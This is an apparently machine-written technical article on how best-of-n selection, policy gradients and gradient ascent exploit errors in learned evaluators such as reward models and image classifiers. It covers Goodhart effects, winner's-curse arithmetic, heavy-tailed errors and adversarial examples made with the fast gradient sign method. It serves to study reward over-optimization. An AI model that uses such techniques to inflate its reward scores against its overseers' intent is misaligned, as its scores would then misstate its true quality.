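# Gradient-based optimization versus best-of-n selection against learned evaluators

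## Learned evaluators and three ways of optimizing against them

A learned evaluator is a neural network trained on examples to give a candidate a numerical score for how good it is. The candidate may be an answer to a question, a robot's next movement or an image. Engineers build these networks because the quality they care about is slow to measure directly. A person needs minutes to judge an answer that a network scores in a fraction of a second. People then try to raise the score, which they can do in more than one way.

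Suppose a language model has written some advice on a sprained ankle, and a reward model (a learned evaluator for text) gives the advice a score of 1.2. An engineer could compute how small changes to the answer affect the score, nudge the answer in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeat until the score reaches 3. Or the engineer could have the language model write a hundred answers, score them all and keep the best, which also scores 3. The reward model makes mistakes, so part of each rise comes from better advice and part from error in the answer's favor. The question is whether the two methods pick up the same errors, and in the same amount. Reinforcement learning, the usual way of training language models on such scores, complicates this question because it only partly belongs with the nudging method, though people often group the two because both involve gradients.

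### How the evaluators learn

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns the difference into a probability of preference:

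P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score difference of 0 means even odds, a difference of 1 means a 73% probability that the person prefers the higher-scored answer, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). If the untrained network scores the rejected Zuma answer half a point higher, it gives the person's actual choice a probability of 38%, and the next update pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. A single score has no meaning by itself, because the formula uses only differences and adding ten to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

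The network is usually a language model whose output layer has been replaced with a single linear layer, which maps the model's internal state at the end of the answer to one number. Lambert (2025), a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this in code. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, so one ranking of nine yielded 36 pairs. The resulting reward models predicted the choices of the labelers who produced their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so by that measure the models had little room to improve. But the test used answers of the same sort as the training data.

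In reinforcement learning, a critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward if an agent in state s takes action a and then follows its usual policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The critic learns from logs of the agent's actions and the rewards that followed, without any comparisons. The simplest method adds up the rewards that came after each action and trains the network to predict those sums. More often, the training target is r + γQ(s′, a′), the immediate reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state and action, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. If a robot receives a reward of 1, the critic's estimate for the next step is 10, and γ = 0.99, then the target is 10.9, and training moves the current estimate toward it. Any error in the next step's estimate therefore carries over into the current one.

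Language model training mostly uses a simpler value function, which estimates the value of a state without taking a separate action as input. Lambert notes that its training targets come from the current policy's own attempts, so they change as the policy does, whereas a reward model typically stays fixed while the policy trains against it.

Both kinds of network output a number for any input, but training constrains that number only near the examples in the data. For example, Q will assign a value to a robot arm swinging at triple speed even if the robot's log contains no such swing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as the reason to doubt its reward model, which had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

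A learned evaluator's accuracy need not drop sharply on inputs unlike its training data. Their larger reward model, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, agreed with labelers about summaries of news articles 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). But it had a consistent bias toward longer summaries, which an optimizer can exploit. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

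### True value plus error

Write U for the proxy score, V for the true value and W for the evaluator's error. For every candidate x,

U(x) = V(x) + W(x).

An answer that scores 3 may have a true value V of 2.5 and an error W of 0.5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 3. The score alone is not enough to tell these cases apart. W is a fixed function of the candidate, so scoring the same answer repeatedly does not average the error out, as it would with random noise. If the network is differentiable and V is smooth, W also has slopes and peaks that an optimizer can climb.

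Studying W requires knowing V, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then use the gold model to compute V for any answer, but this setup doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and what humans actually want.

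### Input gradients, policy gradients and best-of-n

*Input-gradient optimization* differentiates the proxy score with respect to the candidate and takes a step uphill, x ← x + η∇U(x), where η is a small step size. The evaluator must be differentiable, and the optimizer must have access to its internals. Since ∇U = ∇V + ∇W, each step combines a step up the true value V with a step up the error W, each proportional to how steep that function is at x. No term in the formula keeps x similar to what a person or model would ordinarily produce.

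This method suits images and robot actions, which consist of continuous numbers, but not text, because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. One workaround feeds the reward model a weighted average of the vectors that represent words. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout et al., 2026) points out that reward models are trained only on the vectors of real words, so their gradients become unreliable as the average moves away from those vectors. Another workaround scores real words but applies the gradient as though it had been computed from the average, which makes its direction wrong. The paper's method mixes the two according to how uncertain the language model is about each word.

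Crude gradient-based methods can make a language model's answers worse. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested an earlier technique called SEA, which pushes the model's word probabilities along the reward gradient. A judge model rated the helpfulness of SEA's answers at 7.34, compared with 8.03 for the untouched model and 8.67 for best-of-64, and the text was often incoherent. SEA did beat the untouched model on a reasoning benchmark, 49.9% to 44.1%. Lin and Zhang's alternative uses the gradient only to choose single words at points of high uncertainty. It then lets the language model continue from there and keeps the continuation with the highest score, so it is partly a best-of-n method.

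The chain rule can also extend the gradient from the candidate to the weights of the network that produced it. Statisticians call the result a pathwise derivative. Updating the weights with it changes the generator instead of a single output, but still depends on the evaluator's gradient with respect to the candidate.

*The score-only policy gradient.* Reinforcement learning on a reward model usually rests on a different identity. For a policy π with parameters θ,

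∇_θ E[U(x)] = E[U(x) ∇_θ log π(x)].

In practice, the policy produces a batch of answers, the evaluator scores them, and the update makes each answer more probable in proportion to its score, usually measured against an average. The update uses the gradient of the policy's own log-probability, and U enters only as a number. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) contrasts this estimator, which needs only the function's values, with the pathwise estimator, which needs its derivatives. The scores could therefore come from a person and the algorithm would run unchanged. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard example, adds a limit on how far each update may move the policy.

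According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), ignoring the slope of U means that U need not even be continuous, but the estimates have high variance. For example, suppose the policy draws a number x from a normal distribution with mean θ = 1 and standard deviation 1, and the score is x². The expected score is θ² + 1, so its slope with respect to θ is 2. The score-only estimate from one sample is x²(x − 1), and the pathwise estimate is 2x. Both average 2, but the score-only estimate has a variance of 30, while the pathwise estimate has a variance of 4.

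The two agree on average, and both follow the score averaged over the policy's whole spread of outputs, so a spike of error much narrower than that spread has little effect on the average direction of either. An input gradient applied to a single candidate does no such averaging and follows whatever slope the score has at that point.

Some methods combine the two. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) modifies GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores a group of answers to the same prompt against each other and spreads each answer's credit evenly over its words. The modified version uses the reward model's gradient to decide how much credit each word receives, while the scores still set the credit's sign and average size. It beat ordinary GRPO in all four of the paper's test settings.

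In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers, the evaluator scores them, and the highest-scoring answer is selected. The procedure uses no derivatives and, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) stresses, leaves the model's weights unchanged. If developers then train the model on the selected answers, the procedure becomes rejection sampling, and the weights do change. Lin and Zhang consider it a weakness that search cannot recover good answers the base model almost never writes. The same limit applies to rare answers that fool the evaluator. If an answer with an extremely high score has a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in each sample, a hundred samples will almost certainly not include it.

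| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Can it leave the base distribution's support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A differentiable evaluator and access to its internals | The candidate, or by the chain rule the generator's weights | Yes, sometimes within a few steps |
| Score-only policy gradient | Scores for the policy's own samples | The policy's weights | Gradually, as updates accumulate |
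| Best-of-n | n samples and their scores | Only which sample survives | No |

The policy gradient's entry in the last column reflects how its updates accumulate. It scores only answers sampled from the current policy, so no single update goes far from that policy. But Gao and colleagues observe that each update starts where the previous one ended, while best-of-n always searches near the initial policy.

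### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The usual measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized distribution π and a base distribution p,

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/p(x)),

with the sum running over all candidates and the result in nats if the logarithm is natural. Imagine a base model that gives four stock answers with probability 0.25 each. After tuning, it gives one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% each. The divergence is 0.7 × log(2.8) + 3 × 0.1 × log(0.4), or about 0.45 nats. If it always gave the same answer the figure would be log 4, about 1.39. If it gave a fifth answer, to which the base model assigned no probability at all, the figure would be infinite. Best-of-100 stays below about 3.6 nats.

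Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training. Stiennon and colleagues did so partly to keep the policy's summaries similar to the ones their reward model had learned from. KL is less satisfactory for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without improving the reward, while a well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal and add little KL. The problem is worse with continuous candidates, because a gradient method that always ends at one exact point is infinitely far, in KL, from any smooth base distribution. These problems are one reason to compare methods at equal proxy score instead.

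### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: choosing a high proxy score also chooses error in the candidate's favor, so the winner is usually worse than its score.
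- *Extremal*: extreme scores occur in regions where the relation between proxy and goal, sound enough in ordinary cases, no longer holds.
- *Causal*: someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something that merely accompanies the goal, and the goal does not follow.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the fact that the proxy is in use.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the regressional and extremal kinds need only selection, while the causal kind needs an intervention. Best-of-n reaches a score of 3 by selection alone. A long answer among a hundred samples is often long because it contains more information, which is why length and quality went together in the training data. An input gradient intervenes by editing the candidate, and if the score rises with length, it can add length without adding information.

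Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their best-of-n and PPO experiments because they judged the models too weak to produce them. They attributed the eventual fall in true value under heavy optimization mainly to extremal effects. Regressional error alone could not easily explain the fall, because when V and W are independent and normally distributed, the expected true value keeps rising with the proxy score, though more slowly than the score itself.

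## How best-of-n selection exploits an evaluator's errors

Best-of-n can return only what the base model writes, and this limits how often any particular error can win. Suppose one answer in a thousand cites a study that does not exist, and the reward model scores such answers above all others. Best-of-n then returns a fake citation whenever at least one of the n draws contains one. For a flaw that occurs in a fraction q of base samples, this happens with probability

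1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq.

If each draw has a flaw with probability q = 0.001 and the evaluator always ranks flawed draws highest, best-of-n selects a flawed draw with probability 1.0% at n = 10, 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. This probability cannot exceed nq, because the chance that at least one draw has the flaw is at most the sum of the n separate chances. A flaw that sometimes loses the ranking is selected less often. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most n, however wrong the evaluator is.

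Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, not their size. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities. If no two answers share a score, best-of-n returns answer x when at least one draw is x and no draw scores higher. This has probability F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n, where F(x) is the chance that a base sample scores no higher than x and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. When each single answer is rare, the result is close to n·u^(n−1) times the base probability of x, where u is the fraction of base samples that x outscores. Best-of-100 therefore makes the very top answers 100 times as likely, answers at the 99th percentile 37 times as likely, and answers below about the 95th percentile less likely than before.

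### How far selection moves the distribution

The KL divergence from the base distribution is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the answers that win. The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier work, including that of Gao and colleagues, treated this formula for the divergence as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that in general it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which the evaluator scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n returns the higher-scoring output almost every time, so the true divergence rises toward a limit of log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without bound.

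The formula overstates the divergence when the n draws contain repeats. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is tiny for long answers that the model almost never writes twice but can be large for short ones. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a different proof that the formula is an upper bound, which also covers continuous candidates and evaluators that give several answers the same score. The formula is exact if each answer has its own score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function. Where the formula is loose, a graph that uses it overstates how far best-of-n moved.

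The factor-n bound is a stronger guarantee than a small KL divergence. A policy that raises the frequency of a flaw from one in a billion outputs to 1%, and otherwise leaves the base distribution alone, has a divergence of 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a larger divergence, up to 0.19 nats, but can raise the flaw's frequency to at most two in a billion.

### The winner's curse

Most errors are less extreme than always giving the highest score to an answer with a fake citation. A reward model may rate each answer somewhat too high or too low. These errors are enough to cause the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Economists call it the winner's curse because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

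Suppose V and W are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variances σ_V² and σ_W². The proxy score U = V + W is then normal with variance σ² = σ_V² + σ_W², and the highest of n scores grows roughly like σ√(2 log n). For a candidate with score u, the expected true value is

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_W²).

The gain from selection splits between true value V and error W in proportion to their variances. If V has a standard deviation of 1 and W has a standard deviation of 0.5, 80% of the gain is value and 20% is error. Best-of-100 then reaches an average score of 2.80, of which 2.24 is value and 0.56 is error. Best-of-1,000 reaches 3.62, of which 2.90 is value and 0.72 is error. Its winner falls further short of its score but is still better than the best-of-100 winner by 0.66. Multiplying every score by 0.8 would remove the average gap between score and value without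 changing which answer wins.

Mroueh shows that no other method could get a much higher proxy score than best-of-n at the same divergence. If the scores of base samples have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, any policy at divergence K, including one trained with reinforcement learning, raises the expected score by at most σ√(2K). The table compares this limit with best-of-n's actual gain for normally distributed scores, up to the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried.

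| n | Chance of returning a 1-in-1,000 flaw that always wins | KL formula (nats) | Expected proxy gain (standard deviations) | Ceiling at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5.9 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| 60,000 | over 99.99% | 10.0 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

True value always rises in this model, so if it falls under heavy selection, the tails are not normal or V and W are not independent.

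### Errors with heavier tails than value

Extreme errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what happens to true value when the error is heavy-tailed but true value is not. They model selection as keeping candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t and let t rise, much as the winning score rises with n.

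If V and W are independent and the tail of W is sufficiently heavier than the tail of V, the expected true value of the survivors falls back to the base average as t grows, even though their scores keep rising. If instead the tail of W is lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound.

When an evaluator's errors have a heavier tail than the true values, a very high score usually comes from a large error. Suppose a candidate's score is V + W, where the true value V is standard normal and the independent error W follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks only like 1/x³. The chance that V exceeds 10 is less than one in 10²³, while W exceeds 10 about once in 900 draws, so almost every candidate that scores 10 has a fairly ordinary true value and a huge error. The expected true value is about 1.0 for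 a candidate that scores 3, 0.4 for one that scores 10, and 0.1 for one that scores 40. With normal errors of the same variance, those figures would be 0.75, 2.5 and 10. As n increases, the expected true value of the selected candidate therefore rises at first and then falls.

If the evaluator's errors are independent of answer quality, the average true value of the selected answer falls only as far as the base average, because an error is as likely to favor a good answer as a bad one. It drops below the base average only if large errors tend to occur on bad answers, as when the evaluator overrates answers with fake citations.

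Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 random token strings, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama texts and the smaller model's scores on random strings looked approximately normal, but the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Samples give little information about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring strings, using gradients to choose tokens. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, and best-of-n would have needed about 10^582 draws to find it. This is decent evidence that ordinary sampling does not produce enormous scores on such reward models, though it covers only two models and one search method.

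Light tails do not guarantee that heavy selection finds excellent answers, because V and W may depend on each other. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator is unbiased at every level of quality. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The evaluator therefore scores excellent answers exactly, but a score of 8 comes far more often from an ordinary answer with a large error than from an answer whose true value is 8. Under heavy selection, the winners are ordinary answers with a true value of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence also explains why Gao and colleagues saw true value fall even though reward models appear to have light tails.

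### An evaluator that is accurate on average

A sufficiently accurate evaluator would avoid all of these problems. If the error on every candidate lies between −ε and ε, the winner's true value is within 2ε of the best among the n draws, because the best draw's score is at most ε too low and the winner's is at most ε too high. Mroueh proves a related bound for the expected gain. But nobody can check every possible answer, so developers measure accuracy on samples, and average accuracy can be high even when a few rare answers get wildly wrong scores.

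Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume accuracy only on average. Let ε² be the mean squared error on base samples, E_p[W²], and put true values on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare best-of-n with a policy π*, which stands for whatever good behavior one hopes to match, and call the shortfall in expected true value the regret. How hard π* is to match depends on how well the base model covers its answers:

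C = E_{x∼π*}[π*(x) / p(x)].

If 5% of the base model's samples are correct and π* samples only from those, then C = 20. The coverage assumption is that C is modest, so the base model writes good answers reasonably often. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues prove that every method has regret of at least ¼√(C·ε²) on some problems, however many samples it draws.

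For best-of-n they prove that, leaving out constants,

regret ≤ C·log(1/ε²)/n + √(n·ε²).

The coverage term shrinks as n grows, because more draws make it more likely that at least one answer is good. The error term grows because selection can multiply an answer's probability by up to n (the factor-n bound). This can raise the mean squared error from ε² to at most nε², so the average size of the error is at most √n·ε.

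An evaluator can come close to this worst case if it is perfect except on a fraction 1/n of base samples, where it overrates the answer by √n·ε. Its mean squared error is still ε². If those answers rank first, best-of-n returns one of them about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01, they are overrated by 0.1 at n = 100 and by 1, the whole width of the scale, at n = 10,000.

With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and the logarithm also left out, the coverage term and the error term are both about 0.13 at n = 160, which is near the best balance. At n = 1,000 the coverage term falls to 0.02, but the error term rises to 0.32. The limit for any method, √(C·ε²), is about 0.045.

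Huang and colleagues show that this gap does not come from a loose proof. For any n, there is a problem with small C on which best-of-n has a regret of about ε^(2/3), while a better method could reach about ε. For ε = 0.001, that is a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001. The only setting in best-of-n is n, and raising it to avoid missing good answers also makes it more likely to select answers that the evaluator mistakenly scores highly.

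However, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n to within a logarithmic factor of the limit if the ratio π*(x)/p(x) is modest for every answer, not just on average. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition if the base model is right reasonably often, because the ratio is the same for every correct answer.

### The pessimistic alternative

The method that Huang and colleagues propose, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of the selection. It aims to return each answer with probability

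p(x) · max(0, (U(x) − λ)/β),

where β sets the strength of the selection and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Three equally likely answers with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 show how it works. With β = 0.5, λ comes out at 0, the multipliers are 0, 1 and 2, and the method returns the middle answer a third of the time and the top answer two thirds of the time. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.7 and only the top answer survives.

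The method draws n samples, sorts their scores and solves for λ. It then goes through a batch of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one accepted. No multiplier can exceed (1 − λ)/β. This cap limits how much the method can raise a sample's probability, as n does in best-of-n, but it does not change as the number of samples grows.

The formula gives the distribution that exactly maximizes the expected proxy score minus β times the χ² divergence from the base distribution. That divergence is half the average multiplier among the returned answers, minus one half. For any policy π, the average size of the error is at most √(C_π·ε²), where C_π is the coverage coefficient with π in place of π*. Penalizing the divergence therefore penalizes a large C_π, which would allow larger errors. Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because the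 method gives up some proxy score wherever the evaluator could be badly wrong.

With β near ε/√C, the regret falls to about √(C·ε²), the best possible up to a constant, and drawing more samples does not raise it above that guarantee. The method needs more draws than best-of-n, about 450 instead of 160 in the example above. The user also has to choose β without knowing ε or C.

Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH (harder problems) and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. The base model was Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, and each of four reward models served in turn as the evaluator. At n = 8,192 on GSM8K, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy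 by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in eight of the twelve pairings of benchmark and reward model, often by less than the margin of error.

The comparison gives the pessimistic method an advantage, because it used the best β for each pairing while best-of-n used a very large n throughout. Since answers to these questions are either right or wrong, the theory predicts that best-of-n would be close to optimal with a well-chosen n. The experiments show that the pessimistic method protects against a weak evaluator when n is too large, but they are poor evidence that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

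### Counting wins instead of value

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) similarly argue that the theory measured the wrong things. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper. In their reading of its experiments, best-of-n with a tuned n mostly matched or beat the pessimistic method in either accuracy or the number of samples needed.

They replace squared error with the pairwise error, roughly the fraction of pairs of base samples that the evaluator puts in the wrong order, because doubling every proxy score changes ε² but never changes which answer wins. They also replace expected true value, because reward models learn from comparisons and often nobody has observed a numerical true value. Instead they use the win rate, the probability that the method's answer is truly better than a fresh base sample, with ties counting half.

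They also change the coverage assumption. For a multiplier M, they add up the amount by which π*'s probability for each answer exceeds M times the base probability. If π* samples from the best 5% of the base model's answers, it gives each of them 20 times its base probability, so the total excess is one half at M = 10 and zero at M = 20.

Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof again uses the factor-n bound. If the evaluator misorders a fraction e of pairs of base samples, it misorders the winner and a base sample at most n·e of the time. In the problems where best-of-n did badly in the 2025 paper, rare answers have a large effect on expected value, but they have little effect on a win rate because the worst an answer can do is lose.

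A large n still does damage. Return to the fake citations, and suppose that they are truly the worst answers, that they occur in one base sample in a thousand, and that the evaluator puts them first but ranks everything else correctly. It then orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. By the evaluator's own ranking the winner beats a base sample with probability n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues prove is the most that best-of-n can achieve. The true win rate behaves differently:

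| n | Win rate by the evaluator's ranking | True win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% |
| 30 | 97% | 94% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 37% |

At n = 1,000 the user would do better to take a single sample at random, which wins 50% of the time.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than the earlier one: draw n samples, keep the top 1/M by score, and return one of these at random. This is a form of quantilization, an older proposal for limiting optimization, and it multiplies any output's probability by at most about M, however large n becomes. In the example, with M = 30 and a very large n, the true win rate is about 95%, slightly above the best that plain best-of-n can reach, and it stays there as n grows. The user still has to choose M, which is no easier than choosing n, and Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual method wherever people can tune n.

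The theorem's guarantees are weak at the error rates of real reward models. OpenAI's InstructGPT reward models disagreed with labelers on more than a quarter of pairs. If that is the pairwise error rate e, n·e passes 1 by n = 4, and the bound no longer rules anything out. The true error rate is probably lower, because some of the disagreement reflects the labelers' own inconsistency, but it would have to be far lower for the bound to cover an n of 100. The theorem helps explain why other methods struggle to beat a tuned best-of-n, but developers cannot use it to determine which n is safe.

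The two papers are compatible because they use different measures, and each method can fail on the other paper's measure. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the earlier pessimistic method has many times the win-rate regret of their own method, and they also prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a high expected true value. Unlike expected true value, a win rate ignores the size of a rare mistake, so a slightly clumsy answer and one that recommends a fatal dose each count as one loss. When answers as harmful as the second are possible, expected true value is the better measure, and the less favorable result for best-of-n applies.

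## How following the evaluator's gradient exploits its errors

Best-of-n can select a flawed candidate only if the base model has produced one. Gradient ascent on the input can create one by editing the candidate directly, starting from, for example, a photograph or random noise. The same procedure works on a critic's score for a robot action or a reward model's score for a generated image, but researchers have studied it longest on image classifiers. For a classifier, the proxy score is the probability that the network assigns to a chosen class, and the true value is whether people would agree that the image shows that class.

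### One step up the gradient

Each edit follows the slopes of the score, which are computed by backpropagation, the same algorithm used to compute weight updates during training. For example, a tiny network might have inputs x₁ and x₂, one hidden unit h = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) and the score U = 2h. At the input (1, 1), h is 2 and the score is 4. Backpropagation works back from the score to the inputs, multiplying slopes. The score rises by 2 for each unit of h, and h rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit of x₂, so the gradient is (6, −2). A step with η = 0.1 moves the input to (1.6, 0.8) and raises the score to 8.

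In a large network the chain of multiplications is longer, but one backward pass still takes only a few times as much computation as scoring the image once. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the pass computes a slope for each. Someone who could see only the scores would have to change one number at a time and rescore the image 150,528 times to find the same slopes.

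The optimizer then repeats the step from the new position. Software usually clips pixel values to the permitted range, which also includes pure static. Some methods penalize distance from the starting image, but neither technique makes the result resemble a photograph.

### The gain from one step in a thousand dimensions

Suppose the score is linear, U(x) = w·x, where x has d = 1,000 dimensions and w has length 1. Each method takes one step of length 1. The gradient step goes along w and raises the score by 1. A step along a random unit vector v changes the score by t = w·v, the cosine of the angle between v and w.

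In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. The average of t is 0, and its variance is 1/1,000 because the squares of v's 1,000 components add up to 1 and all have the same average. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The distribution of t is close to normal, and the largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 random steps therefore gains 3.24 × 0.032, or about 0.10, which is a tenth of the gain from one gradient step.

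Gaining half as much as the gradient step requires t ≥ ½. The exact density of t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), so

P(t ≥ ½) = ∫ from ½ to 1 of (1 − t²)^498.5 dt ÷ ∫ from −1 to 1 of (1 − t²)^498.5 dt.

At t = ½ the integrand is 0.75^498.5, about 5 × 10⁻⁶³. It falls so steeply from there that the upper integral is about 1/665 of that value, or 8 × 10⁻⁶⁶. The lower integral is about 0.08. The ratio is 10⁻⁶⁴, so a random search would need on the order of 10⁶⁴ steps.

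| Share of the gradient step's gain | Random steps needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 1,300 |
| 20% | about 10^10 |
| 30% | about 10^22 |
| 50% | about 10^64 |

These numbers depend heavily on the dimension d. With d = 10, about 1 in 17 random steps gains at least half as much as the gradient step.

### Directions in which real candidates hardly vary

A large gain in score does not necessarily mean a large error. If the true value V and the error W are both linear, the gradient step raises the score more than the best random step does, but on average both steps divide their gains between V and W in the same proportion.

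The proportions differ when real candidates vary much more in some directions than in others, as photographs do. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, so a photograph almost never contains a faint checkerboard across the whole frame, and training data provides very little information about how a checkerboard should affect the score.

For example, suppose a candidate consists of 1,000 numbers, and only the first 20 determine its true value. In base samples, each of these 20 has a standard deviation of 1, while each of the other 980 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. The evaluator has learned exactly the right slopes for the first 20 numbers, which form a vector of length 1, but it has a leftover slope of 0.1 for each of the other 980.

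On base samples, V then has a standard deviation of 1, and W has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.01 × √980, or about 0.03. Error accounts for only 0.1% of the variance in the scores, so training has almost no error to correct, and the evaluator would look nearly perfect in a test on fresh samples. If the numbers are normally distributed, 99.9% of the score gained by best-of-n is true value.

The gradient depends only on the slopes, not on how much each number usually varies. Its squared length is 1 + 980 × 0.01 = 10.8, so a step of length 1 raises the score by √10.8, or 3.29. Of this, 0.30 is true value and 2.98 is error, so 91% of the gain is error, even though the same evaluator was almost flawless under selection. Each of the 980 numbers changes by only 0.03, but that is three standard deviations, and all 980 shift in the direction that the evaluator wrongly rewards. The base distribution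 would practically never produce such a candidate.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered this weakness in image classifiers (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used gradients to search for the smallest change that would make it choose a particular wrong class. They succeeded with every network and image they tried, and they named the results adversarial examples. They got AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, to label various images "ostrich". The changes averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

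Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 reduced a simple linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger, made the digits hard for people to read but left accuracy at 51%. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds.

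In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks were too linear, rather than too nonlinear as some researchers had suspected. Take a linear score with n inputs and weights of average size m, and change each input by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score rises by εmn, so even a tiny ε can produce a large rise when there are many inputs. For an image of 150,528 numbers, with every weight of size 0.01 and ε = 1/255 (the smallest step in an 8-bit image), the score rises by 5.9. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only 0.015.

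Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the slope of the network's error with respect to that pixel. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a type of network that normally misclassified about 1% of test images misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such examples reduced the error rate on altered images to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, because random noise has, on average, no component along the slope that the attack follows.

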